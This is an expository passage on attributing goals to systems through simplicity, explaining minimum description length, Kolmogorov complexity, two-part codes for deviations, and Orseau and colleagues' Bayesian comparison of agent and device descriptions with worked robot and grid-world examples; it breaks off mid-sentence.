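# Using simplicity and compression to decide which goal a system has

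## Why one behavior fits many goals, and how description length is measured

Goal attribution is the claim that a system is pursuing a particular goal. People make such claims about each other, animals and machines, usually after watching what they do. Behavior alone doesn't settle which goal a system has, because very different goals can lead to the same actions. One proposal, drawn from statistics and the theory of computation, is to choose the candidate goal that allows the shortest description of the behavior, and to attribute no goal if none of the candidates shortens the description.

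Suppose a wheeled robot rolls to the north-east corner of a room and stops, wherever someone sets it down. A charger stands in that corner, so the robot may be seeking the charger. But the corner is also the warmest place in the room and the farthest from the door, so a robot seeking heat or distance from the door would make the same trips. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by moving the charger or turning off the radiator. However, no such test can rule out the goal of doing exactly what the robot does in each situation.

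That goal is a legitimate mathematical object, even though it looks absurd, and stating it takes two terms: policy and utility function. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history of inputs. For example, "roll east to the wall, then north to the wall" is a policy for the robot. A utility function represents a goal formally by scoring outcomes or histories, such as "one point for each step spent on the charger's tile." When the score comes step by step, it is usually called a reward function. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) lets both depend on the whole history of what the system has received and done. The policy turns that history into probabilities for the next action, and the utility function turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

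Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the joke goal as a formula. Take any policy π that picks one action in each state s, and define the reward for taking action a as

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

R_π is a contrived utility function that rewards exactly the observed behavior, so it contains the whole policy. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will therefore reproduce π, whatever π is. Such a function exists for any creature. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, gives the example of an animal that just twitches on the ground. The animal perfectly maximizes a function that returns 1 for whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about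 the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the same construction works for entire histories, because some utility function ranks the history that actually happened above every other.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, pair an imagined environment with a success signal and ask whether a system's behavior makes success as probable as it can be in that environment. Every system passes this test for some pairing, because the environment can be one in which success is equally likely whatever the system does. A stricter test is whether the system's policy is the only best one for some pairing. All deterministic policies pass this test and no others do, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in full in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. A policy that randomizes is never the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that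 would do just as well. For any deterministic policy, the researchers construct an environment in which a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible. They acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which attribution is better, and they suspect that a belief of the form "I must act exactly like this or fail" will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent.

If some goal can be found to fit whatever the robot does, we learn nothing about the robot from finding one, and the choice among the fitting goals seems to rest with the observer. The contrived function also can't predict what the robot will do in a new room, because nobody can write it down for that room until the robot has already moved there.

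A goal that rewards whatever the policy does takes as many bits to write down as the policy, plus a few more for the instruction to reward it. The goal "reach the charger" takes a few words and covers every starting tile. The proposal uses this difference in length to decide which goal the system has.

Much of the motivation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer taking his physical stance predicts a system from the laws of physics and the system's makeup. An observer taking his intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what its beliefs and desires would lead it to do. Orseau and colleagues use examples from Dennett to show that the better stance varies with the system, in large part because of description length. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws give the parabola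 directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The corner robot is similar when the floor is clear, because "go north or east until the walls stop you" works as well as "get to the corner". If a table is in the way, the two descriptions predict different behavior.

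The proposal takes three forms. Minimum description length, a principle of statistical inference, selects the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of the hypothesis and the data described with its help. Here the hypothesis is a goal and the data are the actions. Under a complexity penalty on the utility function, a goal counts only to the extent that it is simpler than the policy it explains, which rules out the contrived function. Bayesian comparison, which Orseau and colleagues use, weighs device descriptions (a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, with no mention of a goal) against agent descriptions (the system optimizes some utility function, perhaps with errors) to compute the probability that the system is an agent, given its actions. All three use bits, or a quantity that can be converted into bits.

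### Short codes and probable events

Code length is the number of bits needed to write something down. The relevant codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without separators. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111, under which the stream 0111010110 can only mean ADABC.

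A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. If each codeword gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length, the weights sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and in the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The inequality holds because each codeword uses up all the longer strings that start with it. The codeword 0 uses up half of all strings, and 10 uses up a quarter. No codeword begins another, so these shares don't overlap and can't add up to more than 1. The weights of three one-bit codewords would sum to 3/2, so no prefix code has them. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix code.

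The weights behave like probabilities, and a probability p corresponds exactly to a length of log2(1/p) bits. Bédard illustrates this with a race among eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others match these chances exactly. Over a long run of races, reporting the winners takes an average of 2 bits per race, where fixed-length labels would take 3. The robot's moves work the same way. An observer with no idea what it will do gives each of four directions a probability of 1/4 and needs 2 bits per move. A goal that leaves two equally good directions reduces this to 1 bit, and a goal that leaves only one reduces it to zero.

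The Kraft inequality also applies to codes for the goals themselves. A ten-bit name for "reach the charger" uses 1/1024 of the total weight available, so no code can give every goal a short name.

Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that if an observer picks a code in advance, the chance that it shortens a series of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. But after seeing the tosses, anyone can invent a code that writes the whole series as the single digit 1. The contrived utility function is the same trick applied to goals. A short description is evidence of a pattern in the behavior only if the observer chose the code before looking, or has reasons for choosing it that do not come from the behavior.

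### The shortest program

The most general code an observer could choose is an ordinary programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed language. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. The second records fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π. The digits occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies would need more than 33 billion bits, but a program that uses an infinite series for π needs very few bits. Similarly, an agent's moves may look patternless to someone who tallies them and still follow from a short rule.

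No program can compute K for every object. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program M could compute K. A second program could then use M to check all strings in order until it finds one whose complexity exceeds a number B, and print that string. This second program consists of M, a few instructions and the number B, which takes only about 2 log2(B) bits to write, so for a large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits. But no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds B, which is a contradiction.

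Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the length of the shortest description can still be approximated from above. One can keep running programs and record the shortest that has worked so far, but in general one never learns whether a shorter one exists. It is therefore easier to show that a goal shortens the description than to show that no goal does. For the first, an observer need only present the goal and count the bits. For the second, the observer would have to rule out every possible goal, so in practice "no goal" means "no goal among those tried". Grünwald recommends restricting the code to a narrower class in which one can always find the shortest description, though some regularities will then go unnoticed.

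Kolmogorov complexity also gives a starting probability for every computable hypothesis. The universal prior weights each one by 2 to the minus its program length, which is the chance of typing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. A goal that takes 10 bits starts out 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as a goal that takes 30. Orseau and colleagues weight device descriptions in this way and suggest doing the same for reward functions. The weights have a finite sum only because the programs form a prefix code. Ray Solomonoff, who had the idea in the 1960s, first worked with programs that did not mark their own end, and for those the sum is infinite. Many programs may print the same string, but Bédard proves that their combined weight is at most a fixed multiple of the weight of the shortest.

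All of these lengths depend on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal programming languages, such as Python and LISP, an object's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most the invariance constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the object. The theorem does not require this constant to be small.

### The shortest description is the most probable hypothesis

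Minimum description length and Bayesian comparison look like different methods. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connect them in two lines. For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes's rule reads

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Take the negative logarithm of both sides:

−log2 P(H | D) = −log2 P(D | H) − log2 P(H) + log2 P(D).

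The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis minimizes the sum of the other two. A probability p corresponds to a code length of −log2 p bits, so −log2 P(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, L(H), and −log2 P(D | H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis, L(D | H). Minimizing L(H) + L(D | H) is therefore equivalent to maximizing P(H | D), provided that the code lengths for hypotheses define the prior.

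Suppose an observer has recorded forty moves by the corner robot, which this time varies its route. On twenty of them, either north or east would have brought it closer to the corner, and on the other twenty only one direction would. The observer's code uses 1 bit for "no goal" and 15 bits for "reach the corner by any shortest route". The contrived function must list all forty moves at 2 bits each, plus 5 bits for the instruction to reward them.

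| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, four directions equally likely | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| Reach the corner by any shortest route | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Contrived utility function | 85 | 0 | 85 |

The total description using the corner goal is 46 bits shorter than the one using no goal, which makes the corner goal 2^46 times as probable as no goal. The contrived function fits the behavior perfectly, but the total description using it is 4 bits longer than the one using no goal. If it were the only candidate, the observer would attribute no goal.

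Vitányi and Li also study an idealized version that replaces both lengths with Kolmogorov complexities. This version agrees with Bayes's rule only when the data are typical of the hypothesis. For example, a thousand heads in a row are not typical of a fair coin. The fair-coin hypothesis assigns them 1,000 bits, like any other sequence of that length, but a very short program can print them.

Vitányi and Li also warn that the best single hypothesis may not give the best prediction. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis gives heads a chance of 1/3, but the right forecast is the weighted average of the two, 4/9. Someone predicting where the robot will go after the charger moves should likewise include the less probable goals, as Orseau and colleagues do by summing over all the goals they consider.

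Grünwald argues that when a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the only reasonable choice of L(D | H) is log2(1/P(D | H)). The observer has more freedom in choosing L(H), because the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. In the robot example, the corner goal and the recorded moves determine the 20 bits for the moves, but the observer set the 15 bits for stating that goal.

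## Writing behavior as a goal plus deviations

Real systems rarely do exactly what a short goal predicts. The corner robot will sometimes turn the wrong way, and if one wrong turn ruled out a goal, little besides the contrived utility function would remain. A two-part code states a goal and then records, in a deviation term, where the behavior departs from what the goal predicts. This allows for errors, but each one makes the code longer.

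Before watching the system, the observer lists the candidate goals and gives each one a code length. After watching, the observer works out the best action at every step under each goal. This is a planning problem, and Orseau and colleagues solve it separately for every goal, using a model of how the environment responds to actions. For each goal, the observer then records how many times the system deviated from the best action, when it did so and what it did instead. The observer chooses the goal with the smallest sum of its own code length and the length of this record, as in the forty-move example.

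Suppose the robot makes 100 moves, each in one of four directions. The observer considers 16 equally likely goals, and every goal makes exactly one direction best at each step. With no goal, the moves cost 2 bits each, or 200 bits. Under the goal that fits best, the robot departs from the best direction on 10 steps, and the description has four pieces:

- Naming the goal takes log2(16) = 4 bits.
- The number of deviations could be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it takes log2(101) ≈ 6.7 bits.
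- There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 steps out of 100, so saying which steps they were takes log2 C(100,10) ≈ 44.0 bits.
- Each deviation went in one of three other directions, which takes 10 × log2(3) ≈ 15.8 bits.

The total is about 70.5 bits, a saving of 129.5. Anyone with the floor plan can recover all 100 moves from this description by computing the best directions and correcting ten of them. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* handles positions in the same way, by numbering all the possible selections and sending the number of the one that applies.

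If the robot deviated on 60 steps, the goal would still shorten the description slightly, because a robot moving at random would deviate on about 75. The goal would also shorten the description of a robot that never took the best direction, to about 169 bits, because knowing the goal would rule out one of the four directions at every step. An observer who doesn't want to attribute the goal to that robot has to exclude error rates above chance.

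### When a more detailed goal pays for itself

Suppose the direct route crossed a strip of black floor on six of the ten deviations and on no other step, and the robot went around the strip each time. The observer can add a clause to the goal, making it "reach the corner and keep off black floor". Only four deviations remain, and the description takes 4 + 6.7 + 21.9 + 6.3 ≈ 38.9 bits plus the length of the clause. The refined goal therefore gives a shorter description only if the clause takes less than about 31.6 bits.

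The length of a clause depends on the observer's language. If the language offers 4,096 equally likely clauses, each takes 12 bits, and the refined description comes to 50.9 bits. That is 19.6 bits shorter than the plain one, which makes the refined goal almost 800,000 times as probable. The 16 four-bit names already use up all the weight that the Kraft inequality allows, so making room for clauses lengthens the names of the plain goals too. The 31.6-bit limit therefore applies to the difference in length between the goal with the clause and the goal without it.

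By the same arithmetic, the observer does not shorten the total description by writing errors into the goal. A clause such as "at step 37, go west" must name one of 100 steps and one of three wrong directions, which takes about 8.2 bits, but reducing the deviations from 4 to 3 saves only about 6.2 bits.

### Origins in classification and time series

The method began as a way of classifying specimens. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed recording the class of each specimen, the average properties of each class, and the deviations of each specimen from its class averages. The best classification gives the shortest record of all the measurements. This idea became the minimum message length principle.

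*A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) extended this approach to theories in general. It says a theory explains the data only if the theory and the data coded with its help are together shorter than the data alone. One example fits straight lines to scattered points, some of which may be background noise. Listing the points takes 317.7 bits, coding them with the best single line takes 294.9, and using two lines takes 298.7, so one line is the best explanation. For another set of points, the best single line takes 320.8 bits, which is longer than listing them, so it explains nothing. In the same way, we conclude that a system has no goal when no candidate goal shortens the description of its behavior.

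Wallace and Georgeff also report a case that comes close to goal attribution. Some scholars believed that the builders of the Neolithic stone circles in the British Isles used a precise unit of length and Pythagorean triangles. A message-length analysis of Irish circles found a shorter explanation, in which the builders aimed only for something roughly circular and smooth.

*Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) applied the idea to time series and started minimum description length. According to Grünwald, Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by then but developed his own mostly independently. Rissanen refused to assume that any true source had generated the data. In his view, noise is whatever a given model fails to compress, and it is always possible that another model could compress it. In this sense, a deviation is a move that the goal does not predict, and not necessarily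 a mistake by the system.

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) also count bits, but to measure the ability of AI systems rather than their goals. They find that reconstructing objects such as chess moves takes fewer bits when the system has tools or an environment that rules out illegal moves. The robot example needs a similar correction if a wall blocks one of the directions, because neither description should then use bits to rule that direction out.

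### Coding the deviations

The 66.5 bits that the example spends on the moves, after naming the goal, depend on how the observer expects errors to occur. Orseau and colleagues use an agent that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. For a fixed ε, the robot's moves cost

90 × log2(1/(1 − ε)) + 10 × log2(3/ε) bits.

At ε = 0.1 the description takes 62.7 bits, fewer than the 66.5, but only because the observer happened to guess the right rate. It takes 83.6 bits at ε = 0.01 and 115.8 bits at ε = 0.5.

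An observer who doesn't know the rate can include it in the description, but must choose how precisely to state it. Stating it to the nearest hundredth takes 6.7 bits, for a total of 69.4. Wallace and Boulton calculated that the best tolerance for a proportion is on the order of one over the square root of the number of observations, which is 0.1 for 100 moves. With only ten possible rates (5%, 15% and so on), naming one takes 3.3 bits. The closest rates fit slightly worse, but the total falls to 67.6. Grünwald gives the general rule that each parameter should take about half of log2(n) bits for n observations. The same rule applies to numbers inside a goal. After 100 observations, the setting in "keep the temperature near 20" should take about 3 bits, and further decimal places would add more bits than they save.

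The alternative is to leave the rate unstated and average over all the values it could have. If every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average probability of one particular pattern of 10 deviations in 100 steps is

∫ ε^10 (1 − ε)^90 dε = 1 / (101 × C(100,10)).

Its negative logarithm is log2(101) + log2 C(100,10), which is exactly the number of bits the observer used to encode how many deviations there were and where they occurred. The 66.5 bits were therefore already an average over error rates. *The information content of a multistate distribution* (Boulton and Wallace, 1969) resolved a similar puzzle about two formulas for the information in a population, which differed in what the reader had to know beforehand. The formulas became essentially equivalent once both included the bits needed to encode that knowledge.

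The observer can reach the same figure without an integral by using a prequential code, which predicts one step at a time. After t steps with k deviations, the observer assigns probability (k + 1)/(t + 2) to the next step being a deviation, then counts the bits needed to encode what happens. The total after 100 steps is again 66.5 bits, regardless of the order of the deviations. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) recommends prequential codes for neural networks, because two-part codes are generally longer than necessary and there is no natural way to write down millions of parameters.

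Goal attribution has to name a goal, so it makes sense to state the goal and average only over the error rate. Averaging over the goals as well would give the probability of the behavior under the whole list of goals, without naming any of them. Wallace and Georgeff make the same division when they infer a machine from its output, stating the machine's structure and integrating over its transition probabilities.

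All these codes use the same number of bits for every wrong direction, including one that sends the robot down the stairs. Boltzmann noise makes worse errors rarer by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means a more reliable agent. Suppose that at each step one wrong direction loses one unit of value and the other two lose two units each, and that each unit lost makes a direction eight times less probable. The best direction then takes about 0.2 bits to encode, the smaller error 3.2 bits and the larger errors 6.2 bits each.

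| How the observer codes the deviations | Bits for the 100 moves, given the goal |
|---|---|
| Error rate fixed in advance at 10% | 62.7 |
| Error rate fixed in advance at 1% | 83.6 |
| Rate stated to the nearest hundredth | 69.4 |
| Rate chosen from ten values | 67.6 |
| Rate averaged over | 66.5 |
| Boltzmann noise, all ten errors cheap | 50.9 |
| Boltzmann noise, all ten errors costly | 80.9 |

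If the robot only makes errors that lose little utility, Boltzmann noise shortens the description a lot, and the pattern of errors becomes evidence for the goal. However, the utility function must now specify how much better each action is, not just which one is best. Doubling every value leaves the best direction unchanged but makes errors rarer, just as doubling β would.

### Separating structure from noise

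Kolmogorov proposed a general account of this trade-off in 1974, in which a model is a finite set of possible records that includes the actual one. For the plain corner goal, the set contains every 100-move record with exactly ten deviations. The length of the model is the number of bits needed to describe the set, and picking out the actual record from a set S takes log2 |S| more bits. Kolmogorov's structure function gives, for each limit α, the smallest log2 |S| among the sets that contain the record and take at most α bits to describe.

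The contrived function takes the 50.9-bit description from the row above and adds a 5-bit instruction to reward that behavior, rather than listing the robot's moves one by one.

| Model | Bits to describe the model | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Corner, ten deviations | 10.7 | 59.8 | 70.5 |
| Corner, keep off black floor, four deviations | 22.7 | 28.2 | 50.9 |
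| Contrived function | 55.9 | 0 | 55.9 |

The contrived function is only 5 bits longer than the best goal in a language that lets it reuse a good description, so total length alone gives little reason to reject it. It differs from the best goal by counting the four leftover errors as part of the goal. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* describes this as the general pattern of overfitting. As the number of bits allowed for the model grows, the total length falls until the model has captured all the regularity. After that the total stays level, and extra bits in the model only describe noise. The simplest model that reaches the minimum total is the minimal sufficient statistic.

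They also measure how well a model fits by its randomness deficiency, log2 |S| − K(x | S), where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that picks out the record x given the set S. The deficiency is close to zero when the record is a typical member of the set. The robot's record is not typical under the plain corner goal. If ten deviations fell at random among 100 steps, the chance that they included all six steps at the black floor would be about one in 5.7 million. A program that uses this pattern can pick out the record in fewer than 59.8 bits.

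Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for any budget, the model with the shortest two-part code also has the smallest deficiency, up to logarithmic terms. An observer can therefore find a good fit by searching for short codes. But no program can approximate the deficiency to any useful precision, so the observer can never certify that the remaining errors have no pattern.

Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* studies sophistication, the number of bits in the structural part of an optimal two-part code. In a record of planetary positions, the structure is the laws of gravity with their settings, and the noise is the measurement errors. A long series of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication. In the third row of the table, the structure takes 22.7 bits and the noise 28.2. Vitányi also proves that some objects have almost no noise, so the simplest explanation of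 such an object is the object itself. If a system's behavior were like that, no goal could be much shorter than the policy.

The division between structure and noise is not firm, because it depends on how sophistication is defined. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) compares two definitions. One requires the two-part code to be nearly as short as possible, and the other requires only that the object be typical of the model. The two values could differ greatly, and no program can compute either. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) attributes much of the difficulty to deciding when a model counts as sufficient, because a two-part description also carries information about where one part ends and the other begins.

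Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add that nobody can prove that any particular string has sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. They make the division between structure and noise depend on the observer's computing power. A short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom generator, but an observer with limited time can't find the pattern and has to treat the output as noise. If the robot's errors came from such a generator, they would count as structure for an observer with unlimited computing power and as noise for any other.

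### When a mistake looks like a desire

The robot's detours around the black floor may have nothing to do with its goal. Suppose its designers gave it only the goal of reaching the corner, and added a downward-facing sensor to keep it from falling down stairs. Black floor reflects little light, so the sensor registers a drop. The robot would reach the corner sooner by driving straight across, so each detour is a mistake. The two-part code is still shorter with the goal "reach the corner and keep off black floor", because adding the second clause takes 12 bits and listing the detours as errors takes 31.6. Someone who acted on this attribution would plan routes around black floor, but a better sensor would help the robot more.

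Any repeated bias can be misread as part of the goal. The codes for deviations encode each error separately, as if errors were independent, while a clause in the goal is encoded only once. Longer observation therefore strengthens the misreading. If the robot deviated at the same rates for 1,000 steps, with 100 deviations of which 60 were detours, the clause would shorten the encoding of the deviations by about 321 bits and still take only 12 bits to write.

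Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that these repeated errors throw off any inference that assumes errors are random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explains that if a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing the option they prefer, an observer may conclude that they don't prefer it. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward much more when it is close. A person may sincerely plan to skip dessert and then order it every evening. The shortest description that allows only goals and random errors is that this person wants dessert.

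Residuals, the deviations left over under a goal, reveal a bias only if the goal doesn't already include it. Under the plain corner goal, the errors cluster at the black floor, so their code can be shortened, which violates Wallace and Georgeff's requirement that the leftover code have no shorter encoding. Once the goal includes the clause about the black floor, the remaining four errors look random. Clustering can also have other causes. Errors that begin at a certain time and continue may mean that the system has changed its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by adding about log2(t + 1) bits for a switch at step t, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. With 16 goals, a switch at step 60 adds about 10 bits, plus up to 6.7 for allowing switches at all during the 100 steps.

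Adjusting the noise level β is the simplest remedy because it adds only one parameter. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this with simulated biased people, comparing a fitted β with β fixed at 1 and with a perfect model of the bias. Fitting β helped, but it could not always capture systematic bias. For any positive β, Boltzmann noise makes the best action the most probable one, which does not explain why the robot at the black floor takes an inferior action every time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β across human feedback, using a language model to help decide when to change it. This improved the learned rewards even when bias was detected imperfectly. It also means that a model sometimes overrules people's stated preferences, which the paper acknowledges may be paternalistic.

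Describing the bias itself takes more bits and more foresight. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* builds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into its model of the planner and infers them together with the preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that a list of known biases may omit important ones. Another option is to learn the bias from data, which *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) compares with assuming that the agent is optimal or has Boltzmann noise. Learning the bias worked better for several hyperbolic discounters, especially noisy ones, but assuming optimality worked better in some cases without noise.

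An accurate model of a bias can be worth its added complexity. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people are rational can lead to worse conclusions about their goals than ignoring their behavior altogether, while a correct model of their irrationality provides information that rational behavior would not. For example, if the robot's errors follow Boltzmann noise, they become rarer as the stakes rise, so they reveal how much each outcome matters to it. A robot that never erred would reveal only which outcome it ranks highest.

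In the example, the observer can add clauses about faults, such as "the sensor reports black floor as a drop". If there are as many possible fault clauses as goal clauses, each clause needs one extra bit to show which kind it is, which is small compared with the 31.6 bits needed to encode the detours as errors. But the sensor clause leaves the same four deviations as the clause about avoiding black floor, so the two descriptions have the same length, and the observer can only conclude that the robot either avoids black floor or mistakes it for a drop. If describing the fault took 3 more bits, avoidance would be eight times as probable, even though the robot's moves fit both explanations equally well. To separate these two explanations, the observer could shine a lamp on the black floor so that the sensor works, and see whether the robot drives across. However, Armstrong and Mindermann prove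 that other pairings of a goal with a way of planning would still fit.

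## Comparing a goal with a description that uses no goal

In the robot examples, a goal only had to describe the behavior in fewer bits than a description that treats all four directions as equally likely, which uses 2 bits per move. This is a weak test because almost any regularity in the behavior allows a shorter description, whether or not a goal produced the regularity.

Suppose the corner robot breaks and drives around the edge of the room, turning right at each wall. Half of every lap brings it closer to the charger and half takes it farther away. Counting one direction as best at each step, as before, the robot takes the best direction on 50 of 100 moves, twice as many as expected by chance. The two-part code with the charger goal takes 4 + 6.7 + 96.3 + 79.2 ≈ 186.3 bits, compared with 200 for random moves, so the charger goal is about 14,000 times as probable as no goal. But the rule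 "drive on, and turn right at each wall" predicts every move. Even if it takes 30 bits to write the rule and another 6.7 to state that there were no deviations, this description is about 150 bits shorter than the one with the charger goal.

The wall rule is a device description, and an observer should attribute a goal only if it beats the best such description. A search that considers only goals can't apply this test. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe model how people read each other's intentions. They assume that a person plans approximately rationally, given some goal and some beliefs, and work backward from the person's actions to the mental states behind them. Orseau and colleagues point out that this method finds the goal of something already classed as an agent, but doesn't determine whether to class it as one. Their *Agents and Devices* adds the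 comparison with device descriptions.

### The two probabilities

The method assumes a clearly identified system that receives an input x and returns an output y at each time step. After T steps, the observer calculates the probability of the outputs given the inputs, once assuming the system is a device and once assuming it is an agent.

For devices, the probability is a weighted average over every device the observer considers possible:

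M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d × d(y | x).

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d assigns to the whole sequence of outputs, and w_d is its prior weight. The weights sum to 1. The most general version includes every computable device and takes w_d from the universal prior.

Orseau and colleagues test the idea in a small grid world with a much narrower set of devices. The system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to its own last action, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A device that always takes the same action in the same context can be written as a table with one action per context, and there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, such tables. Devices may also act randomly, with separate action probabilities in each context, and the observer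 averages over all possible values of these probabilities. If the system has been in a context n times and took a certain action k times, the average gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) that it takes that action next. This probability is 1/4 on the first visit to a context, and if the system keeps repeating the same action there, it rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

The agent side also averages, over goals instead of tables. Finding the best actions under a utility function u requires a value for each possible action y after the history h:

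V_u(h, y) = E[ u(hyx) + γ × max V_u(hyx, y′) ].

E is the average over the inputs x that the environment might return, u(hyx) is the utility at this step, and the maximum is over the next action y′. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later utility count for less. In the grid world, each of the four goals gives utility 1 for reaching one balloon and 0 everywhere else, so with discounting the best actions are those on a shortest route to that balloon.

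As before, the agent departs from the best actions at a rate ε. Averaging over all values of ε gives

π_u(y | x) = (product over steps of 1/m) × 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)).

T⁺ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, and C(T, T⁺) counts the ways to choose those steps. On each of those steps m is the number of best actions, and on every other step it is the number of remaining actions. A perfect run therefore has two sources of length: the T + 1 for the unknown error rate, and any steps at which several actions were equally good. Finally, the observer averages over goals:

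M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u × π_u(y | x),

with w_u = 1/4 for each balloon.

Orseau and colleagues give the agent side and the device side a prior probability of 1/2 each. The halves cancel in Bayes's rule, which leaves

P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

### Results in the grid world

The paper reports each probability as a negative natural logarithm, which is a code length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Smaller numbers mean shorter descriptions.

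| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.47 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 |

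(For the wall follower the paper prints 17.24 where the two likelihoods imply 25.46.)

In the second row, M_g is e^−11.31 and M_d is e^−18.16. Their ratio is e^6.85, or about 944, so the posterior probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%. The difference of 6.85 nats is about 9.9 bits, which corresponds to odds of close to 2^10 to 1.

The step-by-step rule roughly reproduces the 18.01 nats reported for circling. A triangle going around a square of four cells meets the same four contexts repeatedly. Over 25 steps, it meets three of them six times and one seven times. Six identical actions in one context have a combined probability of 1/84, and seven have 1/120, so the total is 3 × ln 84 + ln 120 ≈ 18.1 nats. Giving each direction probability 1/4 would take 25 × ln 4 ≈ 34.7 nats, so the agent description is longer than a description that predicts nothing.

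The slow route tests tolerance for error well. It took 66 moves, 30 more than necessary, and each move changes the distance to the balloon by at most one, so at least 15 moves were wrong. The agent description, in which the system is going to the balloon, is still shorter, because the balloon is hard to reach and few other rules would get there. Describing the moves as random takes 91.5 nats. The device description takes about 8 fewer, and the agent description about 19.5 fewer.

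For the random run, the formula gives the device a posterior probability of about 92%, since e^2.47 is about 11.8 and 11.8/12.8 is 0.92. But describing the run as picking each direction with probability 1/4 would take only 138.6 nats, less than either the agent or the device description. Neither a goal nor a reactive rule compresses this behavior, and the 2.47-nat difference between them reflects only how much length each description uses to fit noise. The formula can't return "neither" because it divides all the probability between agent and device. To allow that answer, an observer has to include pure chance as a third description, as the robot examples did.

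The triangle also had no goal of its own in any of these runs, because the experimenter could steer it through any sequence of moves. The experiment therefore tests whether the calculation agrees with our intuitions about a path. Orseau and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with human judgments to later work.

### Allowing the goal to change

In another run the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. No single balloon explains the whole path, so describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal takes 92.14 nats. The device description takes 64.49 nats and is favored by a factor of about a trillion. If the observer allows the goal to change, the agent description takes only 30.30 nats, which is about 89 bits shorter than with a fixed goal and 34.18 nats shorter than the device description.

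The tool that makes this possible comes from data compression, where a file may change character partway through. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, describe a prior over all sequences of models, in which the chance of switching to a different model at step t is 1/t. The chance of never switching in n steps is then

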